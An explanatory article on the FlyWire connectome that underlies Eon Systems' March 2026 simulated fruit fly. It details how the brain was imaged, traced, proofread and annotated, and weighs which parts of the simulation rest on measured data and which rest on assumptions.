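# The connectome data behind Eon Systems' 2026 fruit fly brain simulation

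## What Eon announced and what a connectome records

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that aims to emulate brains on computers, showed a simulated fruit fly walking, grooming and feeding in a virtual world. A computer model of a fly's brain steered the simulated body. The brain model is based on a connectome, which is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses through which they pass signals to each other. Eon used FlyWire, a public connectome of the brain of one adult female *Drosophila melanogaster*, which was corrected by a community also called FlyWire.

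To judge what Eon showed, readers need to know whose data went into the simulated fly. They also need to know which of its numbers came from images of one fly's brain and which had to come from recordings in other flies, earlier models, fitting, or a programmer's choice.

### The announcement

The public first saw the simulation in a video that Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon, posted on X in the first week of March. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, a newsletter essay critical of the company, describes the video. On the left, a virtual fly wanders around a sandpit looking for pieces of banana and sometimes stops to groom. On the right, dots in the shape of a fly brain flicker above the caption "simultaneous brain emulation". In the accompanying text, quoted in Tangermann's *Researchers Upload Fly’s Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, Wissner-Gross wrote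 that viewers were seeing "a copy of a biological brain", not an animation or a program trained to imitate a fly.

Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, went further on 8 March with the sentence "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Eon had taken the FlyWire connectome, applied a simple neuron model and used the result to control a body in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, wrote Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. It was "crazy that this worked", Andregg added, with only four things:

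1. the graph of connections, meaning which neuron contacts which;
2. the weights, meaning how strongly one neuron acts on another, taken from the number of synapses between them;
3. a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit;
4. leaky integrate-and-fire, a simple rule for when a neuron fires.

Andregg concluded from this short list that the brain's architecture holds much of the information and the neuron model little, which would help efforts to emulate larger brains. But the demonstration also needed a simulated body with controllers that could already make it walk, which the list omits. The "91% behavior accuracy" that Andregg credited to the uploaded fly likewise comes from tests of the brain model in 2024, before it had a body.

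The post included caveats. Nobody had scanned the fly's body, so Eon could not trace the neurons that drive its muscles. The neuron model has no rule for changing synapses with experience, so the simulated fly cannot form long-term memories.

On 10 March, Eon Systems published a longer and much more restrained technical post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). It describes the work as an "integration effort", still in progress, that joins existing brain models to existing body models. It also warns against treating the result as rigorous proof that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does. That warning is hard to reconcile with the conclusion Andregg had drawn two days earlier. Neuroscientists soon objected to the word "uploaded".

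The connectome Eon used came from FlyWire. Wissner-Gross's announcement names FlyWire as the source, in a passage that Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* reprints, and both of Eon's March posts credit it too. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* incorrectly reported that Eon had mapped the fly's wiring itself from electron microscope data. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) presented the connectome in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, having traced it from images that another group had released in 2018.

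Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, belonged to the FlyWire consortium and was first author of the brain model Eon built on. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes that model and appeared in *Nature* in October 2024, alongside the connectome itself. The wiring data and the method for simulating neural activity from them were therefore both public well over a year before the video.

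### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that passes signals along thin branches to other cells. Its outer membrane has a small voltage across it, a few hundredths of a volt, with the inside negative. Signals from other neurons push this voltage up or down, and when they stop, it leaks back to its resting level. If enough upward pushes arrive close together, the voltage crosses a threshold and the neuron fires a spike, a pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second. The voltage then drops and the process can start again. Neuroscientists usually describe a neuron's activity by its firing rate, in spikes per second (hertz). Some fly neurons never spike and instead pass on smaller, graded changes in voltage.

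Most signals cross from one neuron to the next at chemical synapses. When a spike reaches the synapse, the sending neuron releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter into a narrow gap. The neurotransmitter binds to receptors on the other side, and channels open, letting a current flow that shifts the receiving neuron's voltage. Excitation shifts the voltage toward the threshold, which makes a spike more likely. Inhibition makes a spike less likely, usually by pulling the voltage away from the threshold or holding it down.

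Whether a synapse excites or inhibits depends on both the transmitter and the receptor. Fly researchers generally assume that acetylcholine excites and that GABA and glutamate inhibit, although glutamate can do either. Other chemicals, such as dopamine and the small proteins called neuropeptides, often act as neuromodulators, which change how a neuron responds to its other inputs. Neurons can also pass current directly to each other through gap junctions, which use no transmitter.

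Fly neurons differ from the textbook picture, which comes mostly from mammals. In that picture, signals arrive on branches called dendrites, pass through the cell body and leave along a single fibre, the axon. In a fly, the cell body sits off to one side, near the surface of the brain, and sites for sending and receiving signals are mixed together on the same branches. In some large neurons, different parts of the cell work partly independently.

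A single sending site in the fly also faces several receiving sites. FlyWire counts each pair of sending and receiving sites as one synapse, so one release of transmitter can act at several synapses. A connection is all the synapses from one neuron to another.

Sensory neurons bring in signals from the eyes, antennae, mouthparts and legs, and motor neurons drive the muscles that produce behaviour. The motor neurons of the head lie in the brain, and FlyWire contains 106 of them. One is MN9, which lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's extendable mouthparts. Shiu and colleagues used its firing as a sign that the model fly would feed, and Eon did the same.

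The motor neurons for the legs and wings lie in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, which turns commands from the brain into coordinated movement. Descending neurons carry those commands through the neck, and FlyWire has 1,303 of these neurons. But the images FlyWire was built from end at the neck. They show only the part of each descending neuron that lies in the brain, and none of the neurons in the nerve cord, which number roughly 15,000 according to Preserving Hope.

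This makes Andregg's caveat about motor neurons a little too broad. The wiring diagram includes the motor neurons for feeding, so a modeller can follow a taste signal from the sensory neurons to the neuron that moves the mouthparts. For walking, a modeller can follow the signal only as far as a set of commands, and the images cannot show how those commands affect the legs.

### What a connectome records

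Dorkenwald and colleagues use "connectome" to mean a wiring diagram of an entire nervous system, or at least an entire brain. They concede that someone could reasonably require the ventral nerve cord as well, in which case FlyWire would not be a connectome.

In its simplest form, a connectome is a long table. Each row lists a sending neuron, a receiving neuron and the number of synapses from the first to the second. The table describes a weighted directed graph, in which neurons are the points, connections are the arrows and synapse counts are the weights. FlyWire also holds the shape of every traced neuron, the position of every detected synapse, and the cell-type labels that biologists have added.

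A small circuit in the FlyWire paper is an example of what researchers can learn from such a map. Besides its two large compound eyes, a fly has three simple ones, the ocelli, on top of its head. Dorkenwald and colleagues followed the wiring from the 273 light-sensing cells of the ocelli, mainly through 12 relay neurons, to descending neurons that carry commands toward the body. Neurons downstream of the relays appear to receive inhibition from the ocellus on their own side and excitation from the one on the opposite side. Neurons with more synapses from one of these inputs also tend to have more from the other, with a correlation of 0.78. The team hypothesizes that uneven light makes the fly roll its head and body until the ocelli face the light.

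The images show the route and the number of synapses. The link to rolling is a guess about the circuit's function, made without recording any spikes. Even the labels "inhibition" and "excitation" depend on predictions of which transmitter each neuron releases. A good connectome suggests many such hypotheses, which still need testing in living flies.

The main reason is that a connectome is a still picture of a dead brain. The FlyWire fly was seven days old when her brain was imaged, and the images don't record voltages, currents or firing rates. To measure those, an experimenter has to record from a living neuron with a glass electrode, or make neurons glow when they are active and watch them under a microscope. Both methods need other flies, because this one's brain has been cut into thin slices.

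A connectome also records one animal at a single moment. Sprecher (2024), in *Disentangling how the brain is wired*, points out that nervous systems change with development, ageing, experience and the animal's current state. For example, a hungry fly that tastes sugar will extend its proboscis, but a fly that has just eaten may not. Much of that difference lies in chemical signals and in how sensitive particular neurons are, which synapse counts do not show. Srinivas Turaga, who leads a group at the Janelia Research Campus, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that models built on connectomes lack the biophysical properties of neurons, the chemicals that modulate their signals, and a body.

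The map is still necessary. The review *Connectomes* argues that nobody could hope to reverse-engineer a microprocessor without its wiring diagram, and that neuroscientists have long been attempting something similar with brains. But an engineer with a chip's wiring diagram also knows what a transistor does, whereas nobody has measured how most of the neurons in FlyWire turn their inputs into outputs.

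### Which of the four ingredients came from the images

The graph of connections comes closest to being an observation. Software traced the neurons through the images, and people corrected its mistakes. Errors remain, mostly missing synapses, but a person can check every connection in the graph against the images.

The weights are partly measured and partly assumed. Software counted the synapses in the images, but those counts don't directly measure the strength of a connection. Shiu and colleagues converted counts into strengths by giving every synapse in the brain the same effect on voltage, a single number called W_syn, which they tuned until the model's feeding response looked right. This is partly reasonable, because a connection with many synapses should be stronger than one with few if other things are equal, but across thousands of cell types they often aren't.

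The map of excitatory and inhibitory neurons is based less directly on the images. An electron microscope does not identify transmitters directly, so a separate program used each synapse's appearance to estimate which of six transmitters it was likely to release. Shiu and colleagues then combined the estimates for each neuron and applied the working rule, drawn from experiments on living neurons, about which transmitters excite and which inhibit. The transmitter predictions are accurate on the whole, but Dorkenwald and colleagues caution that the prediction for any given synapse could be wrong.

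Leaky integrate-and-fire is a standard simplified model of how neurons behave. It is older than any fly connectome and was not derived from the images. It needs values for the resting voltage, the threshold, the speed of the leak and the delay at a synapse. Shiu and colleagues took these from earlier recordings and models, and used the same values for every neuron in the brain.

Andregg's list also leaves out how the brain model connects to the world. Someone has to decide how fast the sugar-sensing neurons fire when the virtual fly touches food, and how sharply the body turns when a steering neuron becomes active. FlyWire doesn't contain data for either. Eon Systems says people chose its mappings by hand, "somewhat arbitrarily".

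## How the FlyWire wiring diagram was made, 2018 to 2024

Several groups made FlyWire, and each published its own part. Researchers at the Janelia Research Campus sliced and photographed the brain. Mala Murthy's and Sebastian Seung's labs at Princeton University realigned the pictures and traced the neurons with software. According to FlyWire, the same labs set up the platform where people corrected the tracing, and teams at Janelia and in Cambridge supplied the programs that find synapses and estimate neurotransmitters.

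### Slicing and imaging one brain

A fly's brain is about three-quarters of a millimetre wide and a quarter of a millimetre deep. The finest branches of its neurons and their synapses are too small for an ordinary light microscope, so mapping them all takes an electron microscope.

Zheng, Lauritzen and colleagues prepared the brains of several female flies for *A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster* (2018). They soaked the tissue in heavy metals, which make cell membranes show up dark, and set it in resin. After screening the blocks with X-rays, they picked one brain and cut it with a diamond knife into 7,062 slices, each about 40 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre) thick.

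They then passed an electron beam through each slice and photographed the result, a method called serial-section transmission electron microscopy. Conventional microscopes would have been too slow, so the team built machines with four cameras and a fast-moving stage. These photographed a slice in under seven minutes, about 40 times faster than a standard system. Each camera image covered a patch only 8 thousandths of a millimetre across, so software had to stitch thousands of them into one picture per slice. At 4 nm per pixel, each picture measures roughly 187,500 by 87,500 pixels. The full set, called FAFB ("full adult fly brain"), has about 21 million camera images and takes up 106 terabytes.

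The team failed to image 12 slices of the brain, including three in a row. Another 3% or so of the camera images are missing because of damage during preparation or imaging, and about 0.5% have poor contrast where the slice folded or dirt settled on it. The left optic lobe, which processes signals from the left eye, also has a tear near its outer edge, and tracing is less accurate there.

The thickness of the slices causes more trouble than the gaps. The images have a resolution of 4 nm within each slice, but the slices are 40 nm thick. A typical fine branch of a fly neuron is about 200 nm across, according to *En bloc preparation of Drosophila brains enables high-throughput FIB-SEM connectomics*, so a branch lying flat in the plane of the cut may appear in just five slices. If three of those are missing, the branch is hard to follow. Scheffer and colleagues (2020), in *A connectome and analysis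 of the adult Drosophila central brain*, mapped part of another fly's brain, the "hemibrain", from images with 8 nm resolution in all three directions. That method was slower and more expensive.

FAFB is also a mirror image of the real brain. Several FlyWire members noticed that neurons in a lopsided structure called the asymmetric body appeared on the wrong side, and the group confirmed that someone had flipped left and right during imaging. Dorkenwald and colleagues corrected the side labels but, for technical reasons, left the images as they were. Anyone who takes a neuron's side from its position in the images rather than its label will swap left and right.

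### Tracing the neurons and correcting the tracing

Slices stretch and warp when they are cut and handled. To correct this, the Princeton labs trained a neural network to calculate how far each patch of a slice had to shift to line up with the neighbouring slice, and used it to realign the whole stack. A second network marked the boundaries between cells. Software then grouped the points inside those boundaries into small fragments and joined fragments wherever the evidence for a boundary between them was weak.

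The tracing software makes two kinds of error. In a false merger, it joins parts of two cells, and in a false split, it breaks one cell into pieces. People have to find both by rotating the traced shape on a screen and checking suspicious places against the original images.

Fly researchers mostly corrected the neurons they were studying. Professional proofreaders at Princeton, at Cambridge and at two companies made most of the other corrections, with help from volunteers from Eyewire, an online neuron-tracing game. Each professional practised on more than 200 cells before editing the real data. In the central brain, they began with every fragment in which software had detected a cell nucleus. They then worked through the remaining fragments in order of size, down to those with 100 synapses, and finally any smaller ones that had at least one connection of 15 synapses or more.

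By the release that Dorkenwald and colleagues describe, the community had made 3,013,513 edits. The team timed a sample of 29,135 proofreading tasks, which averaged 79 seconds per edit. At that rate, all the edits would take 33 person-years of 2,000 working hours each. The team calls this a rough estimate because people often proofread and analysed neurons in the same sitting. The hemibrain, which covers only part of a brain, took 50 person-years.

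To check the result, expert proofreaders went over 826 randomly chosen neurons from the central brain a second time. The team mixed these with about 3,000 neurons that had looked suspicious, so that the experts did not know which ones served as the test. They then compared each neuron before and after, using a measure called the F1 score. It combines two quantities:

- precision (P), the share of what the first version included that really belonged there;
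- recall (R), the share of what really belonged there that the first version included.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high. The 826 neurons had an average F1 score of 99.2% by volume, meaning the experts found very little to cut away or add.

That is a good result for the shapes of neurons, but it is weaker evidence about their synapses. A fly neuron has a thick backbone, which contains stiff filaments called microtubules, and many thin twigs that lack them. Most of the sites where a neuron receives signals are on its twigs. FlyWire's proofreaders concentrated on backbones and added a twig only if they happened to notice it or if someone was looking for it. Twigs take up little volume, so a neuron can lack many of them and still score close to 100%, especially if the second proofreader wasn't looking for twigs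 either.

### Finding the synapses

A neural network trained by Buhmann, Sheridan and colleagues detected FlyWire's synapses. Their 2021 paper, *Automatic Detection of Synaptic Partners in a Whole-Brain Drosophila EM Dataset*, estimates that marking them by hand, at five seconds each, would have taken about 40 years. For every point in the images, the network estimates whether the point lies in a synapse's receiving site. If it does, the network also produces an arrow pointing to the matching sending site. Software then groups neighbouring points into a single receiving site, follows the arrow, and records the two ends as one synapse.

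The training data consisted of only 1,965 synapses, which people had marked in three cubes of tissue, each five thousandths of a millimetre on a side. All three cubes came from the calyx, the input region of the mushroom body, where flies form memories of smells.

On parts of those cubes that the team had held back for testing, about 72% of the best network's detections were real (its precision), and it found about 77% of the real synapses (its recall). Because this network was large, Buhmann and colleagues ran a much smaller one on the whole brain. The smaller network did about as well on the test cubes once the team used traced neurons to remove obvious mistakes, such as a neuron that appeared to contact itself.

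The synapse detections were less accurate outside the calyx. The whole-brain detections were compared with synapses that people had marked in four regions, and their F1 scores were 0.73 in the calyx, 0.68 in the lateral horn, 0.66 in the ellipsoid body and 0.59 in the protocerebral bridge. Some of this shortfall comes from the images. Two people who independently marked the same three small cubes had agreement scores of 0.79, 0.83 and 0.73, while the network scored 0.70, 0.73 and 0.73.

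None of those four regions is in the suboesophageal zone, the lower part of the brain where taste neurons arrive and most of the head's motor neurons branch. This zone matters most to a simulation of feeding. Dorkenwald and colleagues also warn that detection works less well for sensory neurons, and any simulated response to taste or touch has to start with those neurons.

Whole connections are easier to identify correctly than single synapses, because one missed or falsely detected synapse makes little difference to a connection that has many. Buhmann and colleagues tested how often the network correctly determined whether two neurons shared at least five synapses. It was right 96% of the time in the calyx and 92% in the lateral horn. Predictions based on how much the neurons touched were right only 39% and 69% of the time. These results support using the data to find which neurons are connected,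 but a model that sets connection strengths from synapse counts also needs accurate counts.

The network found 244 million candidate synapses in the whole brain. FlyWire filtered them using a second network, built by Larissa Heinrich and colleagues, that detects the synaptic cleft, the narrow gap between the two cells. A candidate's cleft score is the second network's highest output along the line between the candidate's two ends. Scores range from 0 to over 200. Dorkenwald and colleagues removed every candidate with a score of 50 or less, along with duplicates and candidates with an end outside any traced fragment. About 130 million synapses remained.

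In Buhmann and colleagues' tests, the cleft score improved accuracy only slightly, raising the F1 score by 0.01 or 0.02 in each region.

### Why more than half of the synapses drop out

A synapse can enter the wiring diagram only if both of its ends lie on proofread neurons. Of the 130 million synapses, 93.7% have their sending end on a proofread neuron, but only 44.7% have their receiving end on one. Multiplying the two rates gives about 42%, or 54.5 million synapses, the number in the published connectome. Most of the others connect a proofread neuron to a fragment of a fine branch that nobody has joined to a cell.

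The two rates differ so much because many receiving sites are on twigs that software lost track of between slices. Scheffer and colleagues found that sending sites in a fly are usually on thicker branches, and that each one faces 6.7 receiving sites on average.

More proofreading would help very little. Dorkenwald and colleagues calculate that raising the receiving rate from 44.7% to just 50% would require proofreading more than 700,000 further fragments. At 79 seconds each, this would take nearly eight person-years, and probably longer. *Autoproof* (2025), a paper on automating such corrections, explains that a person who starts from an orphan fragment has to consider every place where it might attach, so checking a join proposed by software is quicker. Dorkenwald and colleagues conclude that any large improvement will have to come from better images, alignment and tracing software.

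The 2024 brain model gives every synapse the same strength, so a neuron with half of its input synapses missing receives half the input. If every neuron had lost the same share, this would do little harm, because the modellers could compensate by fitting a larger strength.

But the losses vary by region. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel et al., 2024) gives a receiving rate of 52.5% for the left calyx, well above the average for the brain. A connection with 20 real synapses would show up with about 10 or 11 there and about 9 in an average region, so no single value for synapse strength can correct for the losses in both.

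Chance also affects how many synapses a connection shows. If each receiving site independently had a 44.7% chance of being on a proofread neuron, a connection of 20 synapses would typically show between 7 and 11, and a connection of three would be missing entirely about one time in six. The real scatter is probably larger, because when a twig is lost, all its receiving sites are lost too. By Dorkenwald and colleagues' figures, each of those 700,000 fragments carries up to about ten receiving sites.

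Dorkenwald and colleagues found that the diagram includes nearly all connections with more than nine synapses. Weak connections are the most likely to be missing and also the most likely to be false detections. Many researchers therefore ignore connections with fewer than five synapses, a cutoff that Dorkenwald and colleagues describe as "reasonable but arbitrary". According to Péntek and Ercsey-Ravasz (2025), in *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology*, this leaves 2,700,513 connections with 34,153,566 synapses between them. The cutoff therefore excludes more than a third of the diagram's 54.5 million synapses.

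### Better synapse detection since 2024

FlyWire now has a newer set of synapses for the same brain. *New Synapse Detection in the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, a preprint from July 2025, describes neural networks trained on many more of the difficult cases, including neurons whose interiors look dark in the images and synapses from one axon to another. The new detector performs about the same as the older one in the calyx and lateral horn, where the older one already did fairly well. Its F1 score is as much as 0.23 higher in harder places, such as the light-sensing cells of the eyes and the neurons of Johnston's organ, which detect movement of the antennae.

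The new synapse predictions also make the left and right halves of the brain look more alike. This is good evidence that they are more accurate, because the two halves of a fly's brain should have nearly the same wiring and nothing obvious in the detector's design would force a match. FlyWire Codex, the website where most researchers get the data, switched to updated synapse predictions in the third quarter of 2025, too late for the 2024 brain model to use them.

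Improvement is likely to continue, because synapse detectors are getting smaller as well as better. *Towards Generalized Synapse Detection Across Invertebrate Species* (2025) introduces SimpSyn, a detector 15 times smaller than Buhmann and colleagues' network. SimpSyn matched or beat that network on images from adult flies, fly larvae and a tiny wasp.

### Estimating transmitters from the images

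Experts can tell excitatory from inhibitory synapses by their shape in some larger animals, but not reliably in flies. Instead, they usually stain fly neurons for a particular transmitter, or measure which genes the neurons use, and then match those neurons to the ones in the electron-microscope images. This can take weeks for one cell type, and by 2024 biologists knew the transmitter for only about 700 of the roughly 7,000 types in the central brain.

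In *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* (2024), Eckstein, Bates and colleagues used these known types to train a neural network. They collected 356 types from 21 earlier studies and found 3,025 neurons of those types in the FAFB images, with 211,564 synapses. They assumed that every synapse of a neuron releases the same transmitter, and labelled each synapse with the transmitter reported in the literature for its neuron. From a cube of image 640 nm on a side, centred on the sending site, the network predicted which of six transmitters the synapse released: acetylcholine, glutamate, GABA, dopamine, serotonin or octopamine.

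Eckstein and colleagues put all of a neuron's synapses into either the training set or the test set, because synapses of the same neuron look alike and a network trained on some of them might recognise the neuron instead of the transmitter. On 185 neurons that were not in the training set, the network identified the transmitter correctly for 87% of synapses, averaged over the six transmitters. When the team assigned each neuron the transmitter predicted for the majority of its synapses, the result was correct for 94% of neurons. Accuracy also stayed high when the team trained the network on some brain regions and tested it on others, which suggests that it was using features of the synapses and not just their surroundings.

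The team then applied the network to the synapses that software had detected across FlyWire, and compared the results with cell types whose transmitter was known from experiments. The results varied a great deal by transmitter:

| Transmitter | Known cell types predicted correctly in FlyWire |
|---|---|
| GABA | 96% |
| Acetylcholine | 91% |
| Glutamate | 91% |
| Dopamine | 90% |
| Octopamine | 85% |
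| Serotonin | 33% |

The network was least accurate for serotonin, probably because the training data contained few examples of it. It also mislabelled many sensory neurons as serotonin neurons and the Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the mushroom body, as dopamine neurons, although all of these release acetylcholine. Since acetylcholine is the fly's main excitatory transmitter, a modeller who relied on these labels could get the effect of a whole class of neurons wrong. Some other errors, such as mistaking GABA for glutamate, are harmless for this purpose because modellers usually assume that both are inhibitory.

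Across a whole brain, even a small error rate produces many wrong labels. In the optic lobes, which supplied little of the training data, the network correctly labeled 96% of some 29,000 neurons that release acetylcholine, but mislabeled more than 1,000.

Voting also hides neurons that release more than one transmitter. Eckstein and colleagues generally left such neurons out of the training data, and many of the errors they noticed were in neurons suspected of releasing several transmitters. The network cannot predict any of the 50 or so neuropeptides that flies use. Some neurons that it labelled as octopamine neurons contain an insulin-like peptide.

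Each neuron's prediction comes with a confidence score, so researchers can set doubtful cases aside. *Aminergic and peptidergic modulation of insulin-producing cells in Drosophila* (Held, Bisen and colleagues, 2025) labelled every neuron with a score below 0.62 "unknown". This works well in a study of a few cells and their partners, but it is harder in a simulation of the whole brain, where researchers must either guess an unknown neuron's effect or leave the neuron out.

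### How well one fly stands for others

FlyWire maps the brain of one female fly, so its use for studying other flies depends on how similar their brains are to hers. The best comparison available in 2024 was with the hemibrain, a map of part of another fly's brain that includes about 20,000 more or less complete neurons. Schlegel and colleagues matched the two maps where they overlap. Dorkenwald and colleagues report that the numbers of neurons of each type and the strong connections largely agree, and that the left and right sides of the FlyWire brain differ about as much as the two flies do. They conclude that the map should be useful for studying any normal fly of the species.

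The agreement is more convincing because different teams made the two maps with different microscopes and tracing software, so the maps are unlikely to share many random mistakes. They do share some systematic mistakes, since FlyWire and the hemibrain are both missing many twigs, at similar rates, and comparing them cannot reveal connections that are missing from both. Comparing transmitter predictions can also miss shared errors. Eckstein and colleagues found that predictions for matching neurons in the two flies disagreed only 7.7% of the time, but the network mislabelled the Kenyon cells in both.

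The match between cell types is also far from complete. In 2023, researchers still could not reliably find in FlyWire about a third of the types proposed from the hemibrain. Some of those types may have been based on features peculiar to one fly.

Real differences between flies are largest in the mushroom body, where the connections look partly random and the numbers of the main neurons vary from fly to fly. This variation makes sense in a structure that stores what an individual has learned. A simulation built from FlyWire copies one fly's version of the mushroom body. Males and females also differ in some parts of the brain, but FlyWire can't show those differences because it maps the brain of a single female.

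Synapse counts can differ between two wiring diagrams because of the detection software rather than the flies. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, a 2025 preprint on another female fly, reports that each Kenyon cell in the new map has 139 outgoing synapses on average, against 213 in FAFB. The two flies may have differed, but the preprint's explanation is that its detector probably missed many of these synapses. A model that used the same strength per synapse for both flies would make the new fly's Kenyon cells about a third weaker.

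## Which FlyWire release Eon used and what its counts mean

Eon relied on FlyWire's public data for its simulated fly and did not image or trace any part of a brain itself. In *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, an announcement from Britain's public research funder, UKRI, FlyWire member Gregory Jefferis said the team had shared its data online as it worked. Other scientists had already begun using the data to simulate how a fly's brain responds to the outside world. Jefferis called this an important start, but said reliable simulations would need many other kinds of data.

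FlyWire changes as people correct its neurons, so its makers publish frozen, numbered releases that let researchers use and cite the same wiring. Shiu and colleagues built the 2024 brain model from release 630. The FlyWire paper describes release 783, which Péntek and Ercsey-Ravasz date to October 2023. Eon's public code repository also uses release 783, so it relies on a different version of the map from the one used in the model's published tests.

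### Five counts of the same neurons

Readers who compare the papers with Eon's material will find at least five neuron counts:

| Neurons | Where the figure appears | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| More than 125,000 | Abstract of Shiu and colleagues | A rounded figure for the connectome |
| 127,400 | Methods of Shiu and colleagues | All proofread neurons in release 630, which the model simulated |
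| About 138,600 | Eon's code repository | The network built from release 783 |
| 139,255 | Dorkenwald and colleagues | All proofread neurons in release 783 |
| Approximately 140,000 | Eon Systems | A rounded figure for the brain model |

All five describe the same fly. A neuron count describes a particular release rather than the fly itself, according to *How many neurons are in the fly brain?*, a guide from the online neuroscience database Virtual Fly Brain. Release 783 has about 11,900 more neurons than release 630 because proofreaders had finished more of them. Many of the additions may be light-sensing cells. Virtual Fly Brain notes that FlyWire's 2023 preprint, which counted 127,978 neurons, mentions a public release that lacked roughly 8,000 of these cells from the compound eyes. If the later release added them, they account for about two-thirds of the difference, and the two releases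 differ less in the feeding circuit than their totals suggest.

Eon's figure of about 138,600 neurons is less than half a percent below 139,255, but the gap is harder to explain because both figures refer to release 783. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (Asis, 2026) uses 139,248 neurons from the same release, so modellers evidently make slightly different choices about which cells to keep. Such a small loss would matter only if the missing cells belonged to a circuit someone wanted to simulate.

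A separate count of cell nuclei suggests that FlyWire has found nearly all of this fly's neurons. In a 2021 preprint cited by Virtual Fly Brain, Mu and colleagues used software to count about 133,000 nuclei in the FAFB images and estimated that at least 87% of them, or about 116,000, belonged to neurons. FlyWire's total is higher partly because it includes sensory and ascending neurons, whose cell bodies lie outside the brain. Without them, FlyWire has about 120,000 neurons, which fits the estimate from nuclei well.

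Counts from other flies agree much less. In 2021, Raji and Potter estimated 199,380 neurons per brain by breaking up the tissue and counting the loose nuclei. They found 217,000 nuclei of all kinds, but another group using nominally the same technique found about 88,000. Because these results differ so much, the higher figure is weak evidence that FlyWire has missed tens of thousands of cells.

### Most of the neurons serve vision

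Of the 139,255 neurons, 118,501 are intrinsic to the brain, which means that all their synapses lie inside it. Dorkenwald and colleagues divide these into four groups:

- 77,536 lie wholly in the visual areas, meaning the optic lobes and the small centres that serve the ocelli;
- 32,388 lie wholly in the central brain;
- 8,053 carry signals from the visual areas to the central brain;
- 524 carry signals the other way.

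Nearly all the rest carry signals into or out of the brain. The inputs are 11,399 light-sensing cells, 5,375 other sensory neurons and 2,362 ascending neurons, which bring signals up from the nerve cord. There are far fewer outputs, which are the descending and motor neurons and 80 cells that release hormones.

About 70% of FlyWire's neurons detect light or have branches in the visual areas. The total of about 140,000 is therefore a poor guide to how many neurons take part in feeding or grooming.

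The breakdown also shows that "central brain connectome", the label both Shiu and colleagues and Eon Systems use for a map of more than 125,000 neurons, is wrong. The central brain has only about 50,000 neurons, even counting all those that enter or leave it. The larger totals include the optic lobes. Virtual Fly Brain calls the label in the 2024 paper wrong and advises readers to cite the FlyWire paper instead. Only the wording is mistaken, since Shiu and colleagues simulated every proofread neuron in release 630 and elsewhere in the same abstract call the result a model of the entire brain.

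### From 130 million synapses to 2.7 million connections

The synapse figures vary far more than the neuron figures, because they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 130 million | All detected synapses that passed FlyWire's filters |
| 54.5 million | Synapses with both ends on proofread neurons |
| About 15 million | Connections with at least one synapse |
| 2,700,513 | Connections with at least five synapses |

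Only the first two rows are synapse counts. Eon repeats the figure of "50 million synaptic connections" from the abstract of the 2024 paper. That figure is the second row's count, rounded.

The figure of 15 million comes from *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025). The team, at Sandia National Laboratories, ran the 2024 brain model on Intel chips designed for networks of spiking neurons. To save memory, they merged all the synapses from one neuron to another into a single entry and scaled its weight to match. For example, 20 synapses from neuron A to neuron B, each with a weight of 1, become one entry with a weight of 20.

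Merging loses nothing in this model, because all 20 synapses have the same strength and act after the same delay. The weights are plain synapse counts, with a minus sign for inhibition. The largest in magnitude that Wang and colleagues report is −2,405. This is probably the strongest connection in FlyWire, which Dorkenwald and colleagues found between two neurons of the visual system, with more than 2,400 synapses. Merging would discard information in a more detailed model, because it removes the position of each synapse on the receiving neuron.

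Such strong connections are rare. Only 27 connections have more than 1,000 synapses, and the average across all 15 million is between three and four. The 2.7 million connections with at least five synapses average nearly 13 each, while the other 12 million or so average fewer than two.

Dropping the weak connections reduces the number of neurons that an average neuron sends signals to from roughly 108 to about 20. It also leaves about 5,000 neurons with no connections.

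The cutoff also affects what a simulation does. Asis added a learning rule to the brain model and trained it to avoid an odour by pairing the odour with a simulated punishment. The study measured learning as a change in the difference between the firing rates of two groups of neurons, one promoting avoidance and the other approach. Training shifted this difference by about 11 Hz with the five-synapse cutoff and by about 29 Hz with every connection included. Anyone reporting results from FlyWire therefore needs to state the cutoff, although this comparison does not show which version is closer to a real fly. According to Asis, the model that Shiu and colleagues released keeps every connection.

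### The "~5M synapses" in Eon's repository

Eon describes its network in its code repository as having "~5M synapses", which matches none of the figures above. That number is about a tenth of the 54.5 million synapses in release 783 and a third of the 15 million connections.

The official data files do not resolve the discrepancy. Princeton University's *FlyWire Whole-brain Connectome Connectivity Data* (2024) includes a table of all connections between proofread neurons in release 783, down to those with a single synapse. The table has a separate row for each brain region in which two neurons connect. A pair that connects in three regions takes up three rows, so counting rows instead of connections would give more than 15 million, not fewer.

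The layout also means that a modeller applying a cutoff has to add up the rows for each pair of neurons before discarding any. Two neurons with four synapses in one region and four in another have eight in total, but both of their rows fall below a cutoff of five.

Two explanations for "~5M" remain plausible. Someone may have left a zero off 50 million, or the figure may count connections above a lower cutoff, since a minimum of two, three or four synapses would leave between 2.7 million and 15 million connections. The published figures are not enough to tell which is right. A missing zero would be harmless, but a cutoff would mean that Eon's network lacks most of the weak connections that the 2024 model had.

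### The release behind the video

Release 783 is the most likely source for the fly in the March video, but Eon's technical post does not name a release. The post's figure of approximately 140,000 neurons fits release 783. However, Eon gives that figure when describing the model of Shiu and colleagues, whose published version had 127,400 neurons, so Eon may have taken it from the FlyWire papers. Wissner-Gross's announcement used the older figure of "more than 125,000". The repository shows which data Eon's public code uses, but Eon could have made the video with a different version.

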